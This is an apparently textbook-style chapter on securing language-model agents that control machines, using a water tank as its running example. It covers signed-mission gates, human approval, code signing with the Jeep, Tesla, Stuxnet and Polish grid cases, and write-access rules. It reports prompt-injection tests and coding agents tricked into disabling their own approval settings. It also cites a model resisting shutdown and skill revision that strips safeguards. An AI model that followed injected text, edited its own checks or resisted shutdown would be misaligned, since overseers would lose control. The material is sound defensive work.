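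Chepuri and Srivastava describe a harder case, in which a hospital robot has to take medicine to station 101 but reads a notice saying that the station is closed and that deliveries should go to station 103. The notice may be true, and the model can use it to plan. But the record of sources shows that the text came from a camera, and text from a camera cannot authorise a new destination. The robot therefore stops and asks the operator, who can sign a new mission for station 103. When the notice is genuine, this delays the delivery.

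Like the single-use tokens in the trapped-ion laboratory, the nonce stops an attacker from copying a valid order and sending it again, which is called replay. The copy still has a valid signature, so the gate keeps a register of completed missions and rejects any order for a mission already listed. The register must survive a crash, because restoring it from an old backup would make missions completed since the backup valid again.

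Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker's chance of getting an unauthorised action past the gate is at most the chance of forging a signature plus the chance of finding two missions with the same hash. Both are negligible with sound cryptography. The proof assumes that the gate correctly determines which actions fall within a mission, but mistakes in that step are likely in practice.

### Results and what the gate must trust

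The researchers first wrote 11 unauthorised actions that a safety gate would accept. The safety gate alone passed all 11, while the two gates together stopped all 11 and accepted all seven legitimate actions. The first result follows from the choice of examples, so it shows that the gap exists but not how common it is. The test also included very few legitimate actions. Even if the seven were a random sample of ordinary work, the true rate of false refusals could be as high as about 35 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

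They then exposed two language models to injected text in 240 trials. In half of these, a second model revised the text after seeing how the first had responded:

| Model | Injected text | Unauthorised actions proposed | Rejected by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Revised | 12 of 60 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Revised | 36 of 60 | 36 |
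| Total | | 109 of 240 | 109 |

The models differed greatly in how often they followed the attacker, but the gate rejected every unauthorised action. This is good evidence for keeping the decision outside the model. It is weaker evidence that the gate would withstand a determined attacker, because the texts were revised to persuade the model rather than to find mistakes in the gate. The tests also used no real or simulated robot.

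In one early failure, the policy for a mission omitted the condition that the robot could return to base only when its battery was low, so the gate accepted an unwarranted return. After the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

AuthGuard-R also depends on the program that writes the mission, the program that puts actions into standard form, the clock, the register, the signing keys and the estimate of the robot's state. If the positioning system reports room 101 while the robot is in room 103, the gate may approve an action authorised for room 101 that the robot then carries out in room 103. If the operator signs a mission for the wrong tank, the gate will enforce that mission.

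An authorisation gate can refuse an action but can't make the agent perform one. If a stranger convinces the tank agent that today's filling has been cancelled, the agent sends no command and the gate has nothing to reject. Chepuri and Srivastava include among the attacks false warnings that keep a robot idle, but their proofs cover only actions the robot carries out. An alarm that sounds when the tank runs low would be a better defence against this.

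### What a human approver can judge

A person who signs a mission approves it in advance. A person can also approve individual actions as they arise. The trapped-ion laboratory, for example, requires approval tokens for some operations. Case-by-case approval helps when nobody could have foreseen the action, provided the approver can tell a good request from a bad one.

Whether approval stops an unwanted command depends first on what the approver sees. The approver needs the tank's name, its present level, the new target and the source of the request, all of which are missing from a dialog that reads "Adjust tank level as planned?" A conventional program should produce this display from the exact command that will go to the controller, because a manipulated model could describe draining the tank as routine maintenance. Even then, an approver who doesn't know that tomorrow's production needs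 the water may see nothing wrong with a target of 2 m³.

Careful approval gets harder as the number of requests grows. If an agent sends 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is bad, the approver sees one bad request every five days on average. At ten seconds per request, the work takes 33 minutes a day, nearly all of it spent approving harmless requests. A second approver may help less than expected. Two approvers who each miss one bad request in five will both miss one in 25 if their errors are independent, but they will often make the same mistake if they rely on the same misleading description.

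The calendar-invitation study and the AuthGuard-R tests did not measure how often people notice a bad request. Google's added confirmations are therefore a plausible defence, but their effectiveness is unknown. Nassi and colleagues doubt that users can be relied on to catch bad requests, since most are not security experts. For this reason, their risk estimate excludes one proposed measure, a countdown during which the user can cancel an action. A countdown also lets the action go ahead if nobody responds, which would be a poor rule for a tank that nobody is watching at night.

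An owner can limit approval requests by asking only about important actions. AuthGuard-R calculates a risk score for each action and requires one approver below a first threshold, two up to a second threshold, and a larger fixed number above that. Ordinary movement along a corridor needs only the operator's approval, entering a restricted area also needs a supervisor's, and disabling a safety interlock needs approval from several people. The score depends on the action's standard form, so the model can't lower it by describing the action differently.

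Approval also takes time. An order to open the inlet valve may be safe when the supervisor receives it but become unsafe if a colleague fills the tank before the supervisor responds. For high-risk actions, AuthGuard-R ties each approval to a specific action, a summary of the state and an expiry time. The safety gate still has to check the tank level when the valve opens.

Some emergency actions can't wait for approval, so Chepuri and Srivastava suggest authorising a few in advance, such as stopping or returning to a marked safe position. The owner has to limit when these actions are allowed, because otherwise anyone who can fake an emergency can halt the work.

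### Requiring someone at the machine

A remote approval shows only that someone has the right password or key, which a distant intruder may have stolen. For some actions, an owner may therefore require evidence that a person is at the machine. This makes most sense when the action is hard to reverse, or when only someone on site can see whether it is safe, for example whether a colleague is standing beside a robot arm.

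Zhan and colleagues wrote rules of this kind for a front door and a night lock. The front-door rules accept a recent reading from a phone, camera or button as evidence of presence. The night-lock rule is stricter and accepts only a physical button pressed within the last 15 seconds. When the researchers removed the presence conditions from the front-door rules, the program allowed all 24 requests that had valid permits but an outdated or missing presence reading.

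Such evidence can also be false. Zhan and colleagues point out that a stolen phone near the door, or a replayed camera recording, would satisfy the rules while the resident is away. A button press is harder to fake from a distance, but it shows only that somebody pressed the button. Unless a screen beside it displays the action, that person may not know what they are approving.

The owner could let the agent move the tank's target between 6 and 8 m³ under a signed mission and require a button press at the tank for anything lower. The stranger's e-mail would have no effect unless an accomplice on site pressed the button. Requiring a press for every adjustment would make the agent nearly useless. The button protects the tank only while the program that reads it is intact, whereas a physical key switch cuts the valve's power directly.

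## Code signing: limiting which software the machine will run

The program that reads a confirmation button, the gateway's list of permitted commands and the controller's 9 m³ rule are all software, and each protects the tank only until someone replaces it. Code signing attaches a cryptographic signature to software so that a device can reject any software not signed with the right key. If an intruder or an agent without that key sends the tank's controller a new program that raises the limit to 12 m³, the controller will reject it, even if the network and the gateway let it through.

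### How a device checks a signature

Software signatures work like those on a signed mission. The private, or secret, key stays with whoever approves the software, and the manufacturer stores the public key in every device. A new version of the tank's program goes through these steps:

1. An engineer packages the program with its version number and the type of device it is for.
2. A signing program computes a hash of the whole package.
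3. It computes a signature from the hash and the private key, and attaches it to the package.
4. The controller receives the package, computes the hash again, and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches.
5. If it matches, and the device type and version are acceptable, the controller installs the program. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

A toy version of RSA, a common signature method, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the public key consists of the numbers 55 and 3, the private key is 27, and the package has the hash 13. To sign the package, the engineer's computer raises 13 to the 27th power, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, which is 7. The controller cubes this signature, getting 343, and divides by 55. The remainder is 13, which matches the hash the controller computed itself, so it accepts the package.

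An altered program has a different hash, say 40, so the signature no longer matches. The attacker needs the private key to make a new one. In the toy version, anyone can work out the private key by factoring 55 into 5 × 11. Real RSA keys use numbers with more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a way to factor those in a practical time on existing computers.

The engineer's signature has to cover the version and device type. Otherwise an attacker could take a genuine program for a 20 m³ tank, with its limit at 18 m³, and relabel it for this tank. Some devices check only a checksum, a short number that reveals accidental damage to a file. Computing a checksum requires no secret, so an attacker who alters the program can compute a matching one.

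### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key approved these exact bytes, but not that the bytes are safe. If the engineer types 12 instead of 9 and signs the result, the controller will install it and then reject a correction from anyone who lacks the key. Anyone who steals the key can also make signatures that no device can distinguish from the engineer's.

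The signature covers only the contents of the software package. An order to fill the tank to 12 m³ is a command, not software, so it needs no signature. Code signing therefore restricts an agent's authority to reprogram the machine without changing its authority to command it.

Code signing often restricts only part of the authority to reprogram a controller. Many modern controllers accept only signed firmware (the built-in software that operates the device) but load control logic from anyone who can connect to them. The 9 m³ rule is control logic, so an intruder could change it on such a controller without a signing key.

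### Verified start-up and old versions

A check at installation can't detect later changes, such as those made by writing directly to the device's memory chip. Verified start-up repeats the check every time the device starts. Nothing verifies the first program to run, so it sits with the public key or its hash in memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. Any mistake in that program therefore stays for the life of the chip. The first program verifies the next one before running it, that program verifies the one after it, and so on up to the control logic.

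Verified start-up doesn't detect changes made while the device is running. If a controller runs for a year without restarting, altered code in its working memory can run that long. If the device rejects its program at start-up, the machine has nothing to run, so designers often keep a second copy that the device can start instead.

Old versions are a separate problem, because their signatures remain valid after someone finds a flaw in the software. In Lviv, attackers replaced the heating controllers' firmware with an older version. If the manufacturer had signed that version, a signature check alone would have accepted it. To prevent this, the device can store a minimum version m in a rollback counter, whose value can only increase, and accept version v only if v ≥ m.

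Suppose version 5 of the tank's program has a security flaw and version 6 corrects it. Once version 6 has started successfully, the controller raises m to 6 and no longer accepts version 5. If version 6 closes the valve too late, the engineer can't return to version 5 and has to sign a version 7. A manufacturer can reduce this burden by using a separate security number that rises only when a release fixes a serious flaw. Some chips record each increase by burning a tiny fuse, so the number of fuses limits how many times they can raise the security number.

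### Storing and replacing keys

Organisations that sign software often keep the private key in a hardware security module, a device that computes signatures internally and never releases the key. An intruder on the connected computer can't copy the key but may be able to request signatures, so the module can require two people to approve each request.

A common arrangement uses two levels of keys. The organisation keeps a root key offline and uses it to sign a certificate authorising a second key to sign software until a given date. Staff use the second key for everyday signing. If someone steals it, the organisation uses the root key to certify a replacement and issues a revocation, a notice telling devices to reject the stolen key.

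Revoking a signing key works only if the controller receives the revocation notice. A controller behind a data diode that only lets data out can't download the notice, so someone has to bring it into the plant. If someone steals the private root key, and the matching public key is stored in memory that can't be changed, the owner may have to replace the hardware.

### Jeep Cherokee, 2015: an unsigned chip between two networks

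*Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes a 2014 Jeep Cherokee whose entertainment unit contained two processors. The main processor communicated over the mobile network but could not send messages to the steering or brakes. The second could send them because it connected the unit to the car's CAN buses. This separated the driving functions from the outside world, much as a gateway does.

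However, the main processor could also update the second chip's firmware, with no cryptographic signature to verify that the new firmware was genuine. The researchers spent several weeks working out how the original firmware functioned, then replaced it with a version that passed on their messages. They could then affect steering and braking from anywhere in the United States. The car was unaltered and came directly from a dealer, according to *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

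If the chip had checked firmware signatures, an intruder in the entertainment unit could still have changed the radio and air conditioning. But the intruder could have reached the brakes only through a flaw in the chip's genuine firmware or in the signature check itself.

The researchers told Fiat Chrysler about the chip in March 2015. That July, the company released a patch and recalled 1.4 million vehicles. After the patch, the car no longer accepted incoming network connections, and the mobile operator Sprint blocked the traffic that the attack relied on, so the route into the entertainment unit was closed. Valasek and Miller did not study the patch extensively and do not report that it added signatures, so anyone who found another way in may still have been able to reprogram the chip.

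### Tesla, 2016 and 2017: signing added, then bypassed

A year later, Keen Security Lab's *Car Hacking Research* (2016) announced that the lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, had remotely controlled an unmodified Tesla Model S, both parked and moving. The car's gateway checked new firmware but did not verify a signature. CISA's *Tesla Gateway ECU Vulnerability*, the US government's advisory, attributes the access to the CAN bus to a flaw in this check. It also describes the attack as difficult because an intruder had to get past several barriers, the last of which was the gateway.

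According to *Free-Fall* (Nie, Liu and Du, 2017), Tesla released an update that introduced code signing ten days after receiving the lab's report. The company had already been working on the feature for a while, according to Help Net Security's *Tesla introduces code signing to harden their cars’ security*, so ten days is not a reliable estimate of how long other manufacturers would need.

The car's individual control units are small computers that could not easily verify signatures, so Tesla put the checks elsewhere. Nie and colleagues report that the gateway verifies the signature of the updater, the program that installs new firmware. The updater then verifies the firmware for each control unit before sending it. This design suits existing cars because it needs no new hardware. But it meets Anderson's first requirement, that a check must always be invoked, only if firmware cannot reach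 a control unit by any other path.

Keen Security Lab's *New Car Hacking Research* (July 2017) reports that the lab bypassed the code signing, which had been absent in 2016, and again controlled several of the car's units remotely. The announcement does not explain the bypass, which could have exploited a flaw in the verification or avoided the verification altogether. Tesla confirmed the flaws and had sent patches to most active cars by the time of the announcement. A manufacturer that can update its cars remotely can repair them quickly, but an attacker could use the same channel to alter them if the signature check failed.

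### Stuxnet: stolen keys on Windows, unsigned logic on the controllers

Stuxnet was malware that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. It passed through two kinds of computer, and signing failed differently on each. Newer versions of Windows rejected unsigned drivers, programs that run with high privileges inside the operating system. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* records that the earliest known sample, from June 2009, had no signed drivers. A driver from January 2010 was validly signed with a certificate belonging to Realtek, a chip company.

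The certificate authority Verisign revoked that certificate on 16 July 2010, 172 days after the signature date. One day later, the security firm ESET identified another Stuxnet driver, signed with a certificate belonging to a second company, JMicron. Verisign revoked this one within five days. It would otherwise have been valid until July 2012, according to *Another Signed Stuxnet Binary*, a post by Sean for the security firm F-Secure. Symantec speculates that someone may have physically entered both companies' premises, which were close together.

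On Windows, the signature check worked as intended, but the attackers got past it with stolen keys. The controllers had no such check on control logic. Engineers program these controllers from an ordinary Windows computer. In *How to Hijack a Controller* (2011), the control-system specialist Ralph Langner explains that Stuxnet replaced a component of the manufacturer's programming software on that computer and used it to load its own code onto matching controllers.

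Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017) describes attacks by two versions of Stuxnet. The early version closed valves so that gas pressure rose in the centrifuges, while the controller's normal program and the operators' screens received a 21-second recording of earlier sensor values. The later version raised the rotors from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions a minute for fifteen minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a standstill before speeding them up again. The early version used no stolen certificates, so better protection of Realtek's signing key would not have stopped it. It probably arrived on an engineer's laptop or in an infected configuration file.

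In a blog post, Langner calls digitally signed control logic the best remedy. He believes existing controllers could support it, though loading a program would take engineers a few seconds longer. Signing would have helped against Stuxnet only if the private key was kept off the infected programming computer, because otherwise the malware could have altered the logic just before the engineer signed it. The controller would also have had to check the signatures itself. Symantec found that Stuxnet hid its changes from anyone who inspected the controller's code, so a check run on the infected computer would have found nothing wrong.

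### Poland, December 2025: a check that nobody had switched on

On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The main account is the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer security teams. Most of the farms used Hitachi controllers to exchange measurements and commands with the grid operator. The attackers logged in with a default account that could change firmware and loaded a corrupted version that made the controllers restart endlessly.

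A signature check would normally reject such a file, since damaging it changes its hash. Hitachi had introduced a check in firmware version 13.2.1, but the owner had to activate it. Three of the four versions that CERT Polska found at the farms were older. The fourth, 13.5.2.0, supported the check, but nobody had switched it on. That version also had a known vulnerability that let an attacker bypass the check, and Hitachi didn't fix it until version 13.7.7. It is unknown whether these attackers would have used the bypass, but they relied heavily on default passwords elsewhere in the campaign, so an active check might still have stopped them.

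The damaged firmware carried the version number 13.5.3.0, newer than any version installed at the farms. A rollback counter that used this number without verifying a signature would have accepted the firmware.

The attackers also damaged other equipment, in ways that a check on new firmware would not have prevented:

| Equipment | What the attackers did | Role of signing |
|---|---|---|
| Hitachi controllers with firmware older than 13.2.1 | Loaded damaged firmware | Absent |
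| Hitachi controllers with version 13.5.2.0 | Loaded damaged firmware | Switched off, with a known bypass |
| Mikronika controllers | Deleted the files | Irrelevant |
| Protection relays, in two cases | Deleted essential files | Irrelevant |
| Converters for older serial connections | Reset them and changed their passwords and addresses | Irrelevant |
| Siemens controllers at a heat and power plant | Stopped them and locked them with a password | Irrelevant |

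Verified start-up would have detected the missing files, but it could only have blocked a device that was already unable to start. Better passwords would have prevented more of this damage than signatures would have. The attackers failed to log in to some operator computers at the farms where the administrator's password was not the default, and those computers were not damaged.

The grid operator lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but they continued to generate electricity. The damaged controllers passed on information and commands and did not run the turbines or panels. CERT Polska says that the attackers' access did put generation at risk, though losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

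The heat and power plant in the last row supplies about 50,000 residents. CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that attack only in August, after an investigation of more than three months. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers connected to the controllers from inside the plant's network and switched them to stop mode. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down, but the staff restored them before any customer lost heat or electricity. The report describes no change to the controllers' firmware. Code signing would not have prevented the shutdown, because a controller running signed software still accepts a stop command.

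### What UN Regulations 155 and 156 require

Hitachi's customers could leave the signature check switched off. Carmakers in many countries now have less choice, because two United Nations regulations adopted in 2020 make security a condition of selling a vehicle. Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to run a cybersecurity management system that covers risks from development through the years after sale, and to show that each vehicle type is suitably protected. Regulation 156 requires a similar system for software updates. The European Union has applied both to all new cars since July 2024. The United States does not use this system of vehicle approval.

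Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect the authenticity and integrity of updates. It does not prescribe a signature method, but a carmaker would struggle to meet this requirement with a chip that accepts any firmware, as the Jeep's did. Tesla's arrangement, with the checks in the gateway and the updater, could be acceptable if Tesla shows that it is effective.

The regulation also requires that, if an update fails, the vehicle can either return to its previous software or enter a safe state. If a rollback counter rises as soon as the update begins and the new version then fails to start, the car can run neither version. The manufacturer should therefore raise the counter only after the new version has run successfully.

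Under Regulation 155, the approval authority mostly examines how a manufacturer finds and handles risks. A company with a sound process can still ship a faulty signature check, so approval doesn't guarantee that the code is free of flaws.

### Signing the files that determine an agent's behaviour

A language-model agent's behaviour depends on its program code and also on the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the fixed part of the prompt, the settings that list its tools, and often skill files, which contain written instructions for particular tasks. Owners often leave these other files unsigned, even when the program that loads them is signed.

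For example, a skill file might tell the tank agent to divide the gauge's percentage by 10 to get cubic metres. If someone changes the 10 to 20, the agent will interpret 80 percent as 4 m³ when the tank holds 8 m³, and may open the valve. No program has changed, so ordinary code signing would not detect the edit.

The owner can extend signing to these files by signing a manifest, a list of every file and its hash. The agent program checks each file against the manifest before starting. Weights with 70 billion parameters of two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes, which a computer that hashes one gigabyte a second can check in a little over two minutes. The check should come before the program opens the files, because some older formats for weights can contain code that runs when the file is opened.

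The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. Contributors included Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. The tool hashes the model's files and stores the signature in a separate file. Publishers can sign with their own private key or with Sigstore, a service that ties a short-lived key to an online identity and records the signature in a public log. Nvidia began signing the models in its catalogue in 2025. In 2026 model signing is still largely voluntary. A publisher's signature protects an owner only if the owner's software verifies it, and it is unclear how many owners have software that does.

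Owners who use a model in a provider's data centre cannot check its weights. They send a request to a named model and depend on the provider to run the right one. The owner of a tank agent can sign the prompt, skills and settings on the premises, but might not notice a change to the model itself.

A signature on the weights shows who published them and that nobody has altered them since, but not what the model learned. If training gave the model an unwanted aim, or someone tampered with the training data, the publisher will have signed the resulting weights anyway. Signing also doesn't prevent prompt injection, because the agent reads e-mails, sensor readings and maintenance logs that the owner can't sign in advance. And signing restricts the agent itself only if the agent can't use the signing key, which depends on who may change the agent's rules.

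### Repairs, lock-in and stolen keys

Signing can hinder an emergency repair. At the Polish heat and power plant, staff reset the locked controllers to factory settings and reloaded their control logic from backups. If the controllers had required signed logic, only backups signed in advance would have worked. A rollback counter might have blocked even those if they were older than the last security update. An owner who adopts signing should make and sign a new backup every time the counter rises, and test that the controller accepts it.

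Some controllers can't be repaired even with the signing key. The attackers damaged one controller at the plant so badly that a factory reset didn't revive it. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* reports that US advice after the attack covers preparing for inoperative devices and long outages, as well as default passwords. For the tank, the simplest preparation would be a spare controller with signed software already installed.

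The owner might also want a way to load unsigned software in an emergency. A physical switch inside the controller's cabinet would allow this without letting a remote intruder do the same, provided no software can imitate the switch. Anyone with access to the cabinet could also use the switch to install any software, so it should trigger an alarm and reset itself after a fixed time.

Vendor lock-in is harder to solve. Whoever holds the only private key decides who may repair or modify a machine and for how long. If the manufacturer closes down, a controller with twenty years of service left may never receive another update. Help Net Security reports that Josh Corman, a founder of the security group I Am the Cavalry, believed large carmakers resisted code signing partly because they had less control than Tesla over suppliers, dealers, aftermarket tools and mechanics. With code signing, a workshop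 without a key could no longer adjust the software it used to.

Dividing the keys would reduce this dependence. The manufacturer could sign the firmware and the plant's owner could sign the control logic, so the owner could change the 9 m³ rule without asking anyone. But the owner would then have to protect a key too, and a small water utility that still uses default passwords may not do that well.

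A stolen signing key is more dangerous the more devices accept it. If one key signs the firmware for a million cars, a thief can prepare a single malicious update that all of them will install. This is a reason to protect keys and to use separate keys for different groups of devices. Signing is still worthwhile, because an attacker needs no key when the firmware is unsigned.

A manufacturer can use different keys for different models or regions, so that one stolen key exposes fewer machines. Critical equipment can require two signatures, for instance from the manufacturer and the owner, but the same weakness may defeat both, as with two human approvers. The attackers behind Stuxnet obtained keys from two companies, and in 2011 the related malware Duqu carried a valid signature made with a third company's certificate.

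## Keeping the agent from changing its own control software

Even when the important software is signed, agents often need to write some files for their work. The tank agent might keep notes on how fast the tank drains, revise its own instructions or maintain the scripts that produce a weekly report. The owner has to make sure none of this access lets the agent loosen its own limits.

### What an agent could alter

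A part of the system constrains the agent if changing that part could let through a command that would otherwise fail, or could prevent people from stopping the machine. Other parts only influence which commands the agent tries to send.

| Part | Role in the tank example | Does it constrain the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Determine how the model responds to its input | No |
| Fixed part of the prompt | Describes the task and the rules | No |
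| Memory | Holds notes from earlier work | No |
| Skill files | Contain instructions and scripts for filling the tank | Only if a script makes a check that nothing else repeats |
| Permission settings | List the agent's tools and the actions that need approval | Yes |
| Agent program | Carries out tool calls and applies the limits in the tools | Yes |
| Gateway rules | Restrict the target to between 2 and 9 m³ | Yes |
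| Stop routine | Ends the agent program and closes the valve | Yes |
| Controller firmware and logic | Run the controller and apply the 9 m³ rule | Yes |

An agent that retrained its own weights or deleted a warning from its prompt might send more bad commands, but the gateway would still refuse a target of 12 m³. If the owner has written the limits only into the prompt, nothing outside the agent would block that target.

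The data that the checks use also need protection. Suppose a gateway allows five minutes of full flow when the level reading is 3 m³ but refuses it at 7 m³. An agent that can overwrite the 7 with a 3 can get the order through without changing any rule. In their study of a simulated door lock, Zhan and colleagues therefore include the stored sensor readings, and every program that writes them, among the things that the guard has to rely on. The clock, the list of user accounts and the public keys that verify signatures need the same protection.

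### The write-access rule

The agent must not be able to write directly to any part of the system that constrains it. Writing includes deleting a file and restarting a program with different settings. This restriction isn't enough, because other programs may copy what the agent writes into a part that constrains it.

To include such indirect changes, draw an arrow from x to y whenever someone who controls x can thereby change y. Let W* contain everything in W and everything that can be reached from it by following arrows. The rule is then

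W* ∩ C = ∅,

which means that no part is in both sets. An engineer can work out W* in rounds. Each round adds every part with an arrow from something already in the set, and the work ends when a round adds nothing. With 12 parts, this takes at most 11 rounds of additions.

Suppose the tank agent may edit a repository because it maintains the reporting scripts there. The repository also holds the gateway's checking script, and a deployment server copies the repository to the gateway every night. The agent has no account on the gateway, so W initially contains only the repository. The first round then adds the gateway's rules, which belong to C. If the agent changes a limit in the checking script from 9 to 12 in the afternoon, the server installs the new limit on the gateway that night.

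An engineer can find the agent's path through the deployment server to the gateway only by combining the agent's list of permissions with the gateway's. The agent's list shows no access to the gateway, and the gateway's list shows that only the deployment server may write to it.

Signing scripts keeps the agent's edits from reaching the gateway if the gateway installs only signed scripts and neither the agent nor the deployment server holds the signing key. The agent can still edit the script in the repository, and the server still copies the edited version to the gateway, but the gateway rejects it and keeps the old one. If the server held the key and automatically signed whatever it found, the gateway would install the agent's edits. They can also get through if an engineer signs them without reading them.

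The owner could also move the checking script to a repository that the agent can't edit. This is simpler and would be worth doing even with signatures, because the engineer would then have fewer changes to review.

The rule is reliable only if the map of arrows is complete. A software flaw that lets the agent take over the deployment server adds an arrow missing from the map, and so does an administrator who gives the agent a password to save time. Satisfying the rule on paper therefore shows only that the intended design has no path from the agent to the limits, and the owner still has to test whether the real system matches that design.

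### Coding agents that could edit their own settings

A coding agent edits the files of a software project on a developer's computer. In 2025, researchers and vendors reported that some of these agents could break the rule in one step, by editing the settings that determined when they had to ask the developer for permission. *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Willison, 2025) describes security researcher Johann Rehberger's finding that injected text could lead GitHub Copilot to turn off user approval in its own settings.

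Vendors added guards for sensitive files, but these had gaps. The coding agent Roo Code protected some configuration files but not .code-workspace files, which could also cause programs to run. According to GitHub's security advisory *Potential Remote Code Execution via .code-workspace* (2025), an attack worked only if the user had allowed the agent to write files without asking. The developers fixed the flaw in version 3.26.0.

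Microsoft disclosed two similar flaws in Copilot Chat on 11 November 2025. Both let an agent that had read injected text edit sensitive settings without triggering the usual check. GitHub's *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025) reports that the developers fixed one flaw by validating the file locations given to the editing tools. A second GitHub advisory with the same title says that they fixed the other by guarding newly created files in the same way as edited ones. Both advisories recommend version 0.32.5.

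Like other denylists, these guards failed in cases that the developers had missed. An operating system's file permissions don't depend on such a list. If the agent's account isn't allowed to change a file, the system refuses the change whichever tool the agent uses. To get around this, the agent would need to exploit a flaw in the operating system or use another program with more permissions.

Such a program may be a second agent. According to Willison, Rehberger showed that coding agents on the same computer could be tricked into changing each other's configuration, even after vendors had stopped them from changing their own. In terms of the write-access rule, each agent's W contains the other's settings, so its W* contains its own settings, which someone checking each agent separately would miss.

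Although the reported flaws concerned software development rather than valves or robots, a company that builds its tank agent on a general coding agent may inherit the same arrangement, with settings and working files in one folder. If the company runs a second agent on the same computer to write reports, it has to check the two agents together.

### Ways to separate the agent from its limits

The cheapest measure is to run the agent under its own user account, which can change its notes but not its permission settings or program. Those files belong to a different account. This fails if the supplier's installer runs the agent with administrator rights, so the owner should check which account the agent uses. A serious flaw in the operating system, which all the accounts share, can also remove the separation.

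Keeping the rules on another machine protects them even if the agent gains full control of its own computer. The tank's gateway can still refuse a request for 12 m³. The weak point is likely to be how staff maintain the gateway. If an administrator logs in to it from the agent's computer, a compromised agent may capture the password, so staff should manage the gateway from a machine that the agent can't reach.

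The owner can also put the agent program on read-only storage and give the agent a separate disk for its notes. Each restart then loads the original program, so if the system restarts every night, a change to the copy in working memory lasts at most a day. However, many systems enforce read-only access in software, and anyone with administrator rights can turn that protection off.

Hardware write-protection prevents the agent from changing its control software. Some memory chips have a pin that, at a certain voltage, makes the chip ignore commands to change its contents. If only a switch inside the cabinet can set this voltage, someone must open the cabinet to raise the tank's limit to 12 m³. The protection fails if staff leave the switch in the position that permits changes, as happened with the key switch in the Triton attack on a petrochemical plant.

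The same protection delays urgent repairs. If a company has 200 protected controllers and each takes 15 minutes to update, one security fix takes 50 hours of on-site work, plus travel. This may be acceptable for a small program that holds a few limits and rarely changes. For software that changes every week, the company will probably need remote updates approved by someone outside the agent's control.

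The stop routine needs particular care because an agent may have a reason to disable it. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model controlling a robot sometimes acted to prevent its own shutdown. If the stop routine runs under the agent's account, the agent can terminate it before it shuts the agent down. Running the routine under another account or on another computer helps, but its command to close the valve still passes through software.

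An independent stop circuit contains no file that the agent could edit. A button at the tank cuts the electrical supply to the inlet valve, and a spring closes the valve. The circuit has to work separately from the controller, because a button that only sends the controller a message depends on the controller's program to respond.

### Self-revising skills

Some developers want agents to rewrite their own instructions. Programs such as AutoSkills and Hermes Agent automatically generate and revise the procedures an agent follows. Zhan and colleagues ask what happens when these procedures control physical devices, for instance through a relay (an electrically operated switch).

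A program that revises skills to raise a test score may delete a safeguard that the test never uses. Suppose the tank agent's skill file tells it to confirm any order to drain the tank. If no test contains an unauthorised order, the instruction takes time without raising the score, so the program may remove it. Zhan and colleagues cite earlier work in which pruning skill files against task benchmarks removed more than 94 percent of the clauses, including conditions on authorisation.

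They want to prevent a failure they call borrowed authority, in which an agent becomes a confused deputy by accepting another agent's unverified claim of permission, as in their door-lock test. The sender doesn't need a jailbreak or a false identity, and its claim may be a mistake based on old data.

Their remedy is to divide a skill into a procedure file, which the agent may rewrite freely, and a policy file, which lists the conditions for a conventional program to check. For an action a, the policy Πₐ(s, X) is true if sender s may request the action when the system is in state X.

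Zhan and colleagues require four security properties:

- Soundness: if the program allows a request, the policy is true for that sender and the state at that moment.
- Claim independence: the decision depends on the sender, the action and the state, and not on the text of the message.
- Fail-closed evaluation: the program refuses the request if there is no policy for the action, or if any information it needs is missing or invalid.
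- Monotonic evolution: an automated update can't allow anything that the previous policy would have refused.

Monotonic evolution limits an agent that revises itself. The system may install a proposed policy Π′ₐ automatically only if Π′ₐ(s, X) implies the current policy Πₐ(s, X) for every sender and state. Changing the tank's permitted range from 2–9 m³ to 2–8 m³ passes, because the old policy accepted every target that the new one accepts. A change to 2–12 m³ needs the owner's approval.

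A short program makes this comparison condition by condition in less than 20 microseconds. It accepts a shorter list of permitted sensors, a time limit cut from 30 to 15 seconds, or an additional condition. It rejects a change unless each old condition follows from a single new one. This test is stricter than necessary. Suppose the old policy accepts evidence from a phone or a button. A new policy might accept a phone, a button or a radio beacon in one condition and exclude the beacon in another. The two conditions together have the same effect as the old one, but neither implies it alone, so the program sends the change to the owner.

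The researchers tested whether language models could write the policies in advance. They gave each of the six model configurations from the door-lock test five sets of written rules, covering locks, a garage entry, a siren and a camera, to turn into policies. Of the 30 policies, 28 passed an automatic check on the first attempt. The other two, both from Llama 3.3, lacked a required condition about the permit and passed after one error message. All 30 were then equivalent to the researchers' reference policies.

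Mistral Small wrote all five correctly on its first attempt, although it had wrongly unlocked the door in 106 of 120 cases when applying the full rules itself. This is a good reason to use a model to draft rules and a conventional program to apply them. A person can take the time to inspect a draft once, but can't inspect every decision a model makes while the lock is in use.

In another test, the researchers asked the six model configurations to update the front-door policy in four ways, two stricter and two looser. One of the looser requests was to accept radio beacons as evidence and extend the time limit to 120 seconds. All six configurations made the requested changes, producing 24 updates. The comparison program accepted the 12 stricter versions and rejected the 12 looser ones, as well as 140 looser versions that the researchers had generated systematically. The models weakened the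 rules on request, so the test does not show how often a self-revising agent would do so without being asked.

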